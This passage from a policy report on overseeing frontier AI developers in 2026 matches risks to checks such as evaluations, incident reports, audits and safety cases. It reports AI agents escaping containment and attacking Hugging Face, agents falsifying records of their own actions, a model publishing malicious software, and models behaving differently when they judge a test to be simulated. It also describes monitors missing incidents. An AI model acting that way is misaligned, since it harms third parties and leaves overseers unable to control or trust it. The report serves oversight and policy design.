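The table sorts the risks by cause and matches each one to the checks most likely to reveal it.

| Cause | Example from 2026 | Possible check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability | Evaluations | Law in the EU for models with systemic risk; company policy elsewhere |
| Behaviour | Agents attacking Hugging Face | Incident reports | Law in the EU and California; law in New York from January 2027 |
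| Behaviour | Agents attacking Hugging Face | Embedded evaluators | Pledge by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Safeguards | Anthropic's filters against biological weapons | Independent audits | Illinois bill SB 315 |
| Safeguards | Anthropic's filters against biological weapons | Safety cases | Proposal |
| Internal use | OpenAI's research model | Summaries of internal-use risk | Law in California |
| Stolen weights | None in these events | Audits of access; incident reports | Depends on the scope of each law |
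| Deployment at scale | None in these events | Per-query usage records | Company practice; reporting them is a proposal |

Evaluations are the most direct way to find out what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company concluded from additional evaluations that GPT-6 Astra had "Critical" cyber capability. OpenAI uses that term for a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

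Tests of a model's behaviour are less reliable. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its scope, but the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, as Mint reported. Both results could be right, because a model can behave well in most tasks and badly in a few. Anthropic's pre-release tests also didn't reveal the behaviour seen in its incidents. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether the environment was real.

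Anthropic has since recreated that situation in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious software, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might therefore behave better on the real internet, but the test can't establish that.

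#### Incident reports and outside investigators

Incident reports cover what happened, including events no tester thought to test for, but they depend on the developer noticing. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August. Rep. Casar's office wrote in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

California's SB 53 also defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls can be reportable without an injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of the records of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI might have had to report the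 July events because of that deception, even though the break-in injured nobody.

An initial incident report may also not explain the cause. METR has proposed independent investigations to determine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing the basic facts sooner.

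Embedded evaluators would already be inside the company when something went wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting outside evaluators on its premises, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Under these pledges, each company can still decide how much access to give.

METR's investigation at OpenAI shows some of the difficulties. Three people spent six days on the premises and had about 1,300 transcripts to analyse, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI limited the investigation to certain dates, excluded its own remedies from the scope and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that concern about discouraging future invitations had affected some of its drafting and redaction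 decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

Anthropic later offered METR broader terms. Their agreement runs for eight weeks, can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. A law could make such terms standard, so that evaluators wouldn't have to worry about whether they would be invited back.

#### Audits and safety cases

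A safeguard can fail without noticeably changing a model's compute use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure that, for eleven months, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons hadn't run on contractors' conversations. The conversations would have used almost the same compute with the filters on.

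An independent auditor could look for this kind of gap by sending harmless test requests through every route to the model and checking that the filter responded. Illinois' SB 315 would require independent audits. An audit can miss a route that the company forgot to list, and its findings can become outdated as soon as engineers change the system. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that audit results may depend on who chooses and pays the auditor.

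A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Regulators use safety cases in industries such as nuclear power, and some researchers have proposed them for AI. A safety case for Anthropic's tests would have included the claim that the models couldn't reach the internet. A reviewer who relied on the partner's description would have approved the exercise, but testing the connection before each evaluation could have revealed the fault. Safety cases are most useful when someone outside the team checks the assumptions.

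#### Models used inside the company

Companies also use powerful models that they don't sell. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The Next Web says the company had no plans to release it. A duty to report training compute for unreleased models could have revealed this one earlier, which is a good argument for including them in compute reports.

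California officials can learn how a company uses such a model from the summaries of internal-use risk that SB 53 requires, normally every three months. One weakness is the gap between summaries. In OpenAI's case, agents posted their first message on 12 May and began the attack on Hugging Face 60 days later, so both events could have fallen between two summaries. Even an honest summary written in June might have left out the early warnings, because the company's leaders hadn't understood them. Officials could reduce this problem by requiring an immediate update whenever a model gets around a restriction on its access, even if it causes no harm.

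#### Stolen and widely used models

Copying a model's weights takes almost no computation, and a thief can then run the model on other machines, so the victim's compute reports would look normal. Access logs and network records are more useful for detecting the theft. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and that its clusters now block outgoing traffic by default. An auditor could test both measures. Under SB 53, a theft of weights is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the law may not require a report while there is still time to limit the damage.

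For models in wide use, total inference compute gives some indication of risk. If it rises tenfold in a month, more people or agents are probably relying on the model, and a fault could affect more of them. A regulator would need usage records from individual queries to find out what they are doing with it.

Inference records are harder to use than records of training runs. Ansari notes that identity checks on customers were designed for large clients that book long jobs, whereas inference arrives as a huge number of small requests, often from software. A malicious user can spread requests across many accounts. Of the 20 ways of overseeing inference that Ansari examined, 15 already had a basis in commercial technology, but he judged none adequate against a state with advanced capabilities running the model itself.

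Query records can contain private conversations, medical questions or a company's code. It would be safer for providers to keep these records and send a regulator only totals, such as the number of requests their filters blocked. The regulator could get access to individual records when it had a specific suspicion. Providers would have no records from people who download a model and run it on their own computers.

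### Should the law regulate the developer instead?

Many of these failures came from how the companies worked. OpenAI didn't monitor its evaluations closely enough or pass warnings to the right people, and Anthropic and its partner didn't check that a test environment was sealed. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should focus on the large developer as an organisation instead of on particular models or their compute. They propose using a characteristic of the company, such as its annual spending on AI research and development, to decide whether regulation applies.

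Entity-based regulation would cover a company's security, internal use and testing practices even when it had no new model to release. It would also avoid some of the problems with compute thresholds, since a developer couldn't escape its duties by moving work from training to inference. Officials could follow the same company over several generations of models and notice repeated failures. But supervising an organisation doesn't guarantee that it will fix its problems, as Silicon Valley Bank and Davis-Besse show.

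A spending threshold could exempt smaller developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁶ FLOP costs $70 million. If a law applied only to companies that spent at least $1 billion a year on AI research and development, a company with a budget of $200 million could train a model above California's compute threshold without being covered. A smaller company could also make a dangerous model by adapting an existing one.

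The two approaches can be combined. Companies above the spending threshold would have organisation-wide duties, while any other company that trained a model above a compute threshold would have to notify the authority and test the model. SB 53 already does something similar with its revenue test. But neither trigger would catch a small company with a small but dangerous model, so the authority would still need another way to trigger an evaluation, such as the leaderboard check described earlier.

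### Putting the findings in one register

The tracking register could include findings from all of these checks. An incident report or a poor test result would count as a finding only if the company had broken a stated requirement. Under SB 53, for example, developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If OpenAI's framework had required monitoring for all tool-using evaluations, the missing monitor in July would have been a clear breach. Without such a requirement, the authority could record the event as a concern and use it to set a new condition.

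The next table shows possible entries for the three cases. The corrections for the first two come from the companies' announcements. The correction for GPT-6.1 Astra is hypothetical, as are all the requirements and closure tests.

| Case | Possible requirement | Correction | Test before closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Monitor every evaluation that gives a model tools | OpenAI extends monitoring and sets rules for stopping a run | An auditor stages an escape and times the response |
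| Anthropic's tests | Confirm that test environments are isolated | Anthropic and its partners check each environment before use | An outsider checks a random sample of partners' environments |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Don't release a model that fails agreed alignment tests | OpenAI retrains the model or keeps it unreleased | Independent evaluators run tests that the developer hasn't seen |

Each entry would include compute records as supporting evidence. These could help an auditor find the relevant runs, judge whether the company had supplied all the transcripts, and check that the monitor had been operating. The register should link entries by company as well as by model, because a weakness in one evaluation system can affect every model tested with it.

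The person who closes an entry shouldn't be the person responsible for the problem. In its review of training environments, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, leaving flawed environments in use. Anthropic also found in tests that one set of new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated. A company could install such a monitor on time without fixing the problem.

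OpenAI's September incident would have tested its August corrections. In July, agents had regained internet access 11 days before the company's security alert. In September, according to Mint, an alert came after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. Under the company's August rules, staff had to pause activity after the most severe alerts unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, though Mint doesn't say whether this alert was in that category. Detection was much faster, but an agent had again escaped its restrictions, so an authority should have kept the containment entry open and asked why stopping the run took so long.
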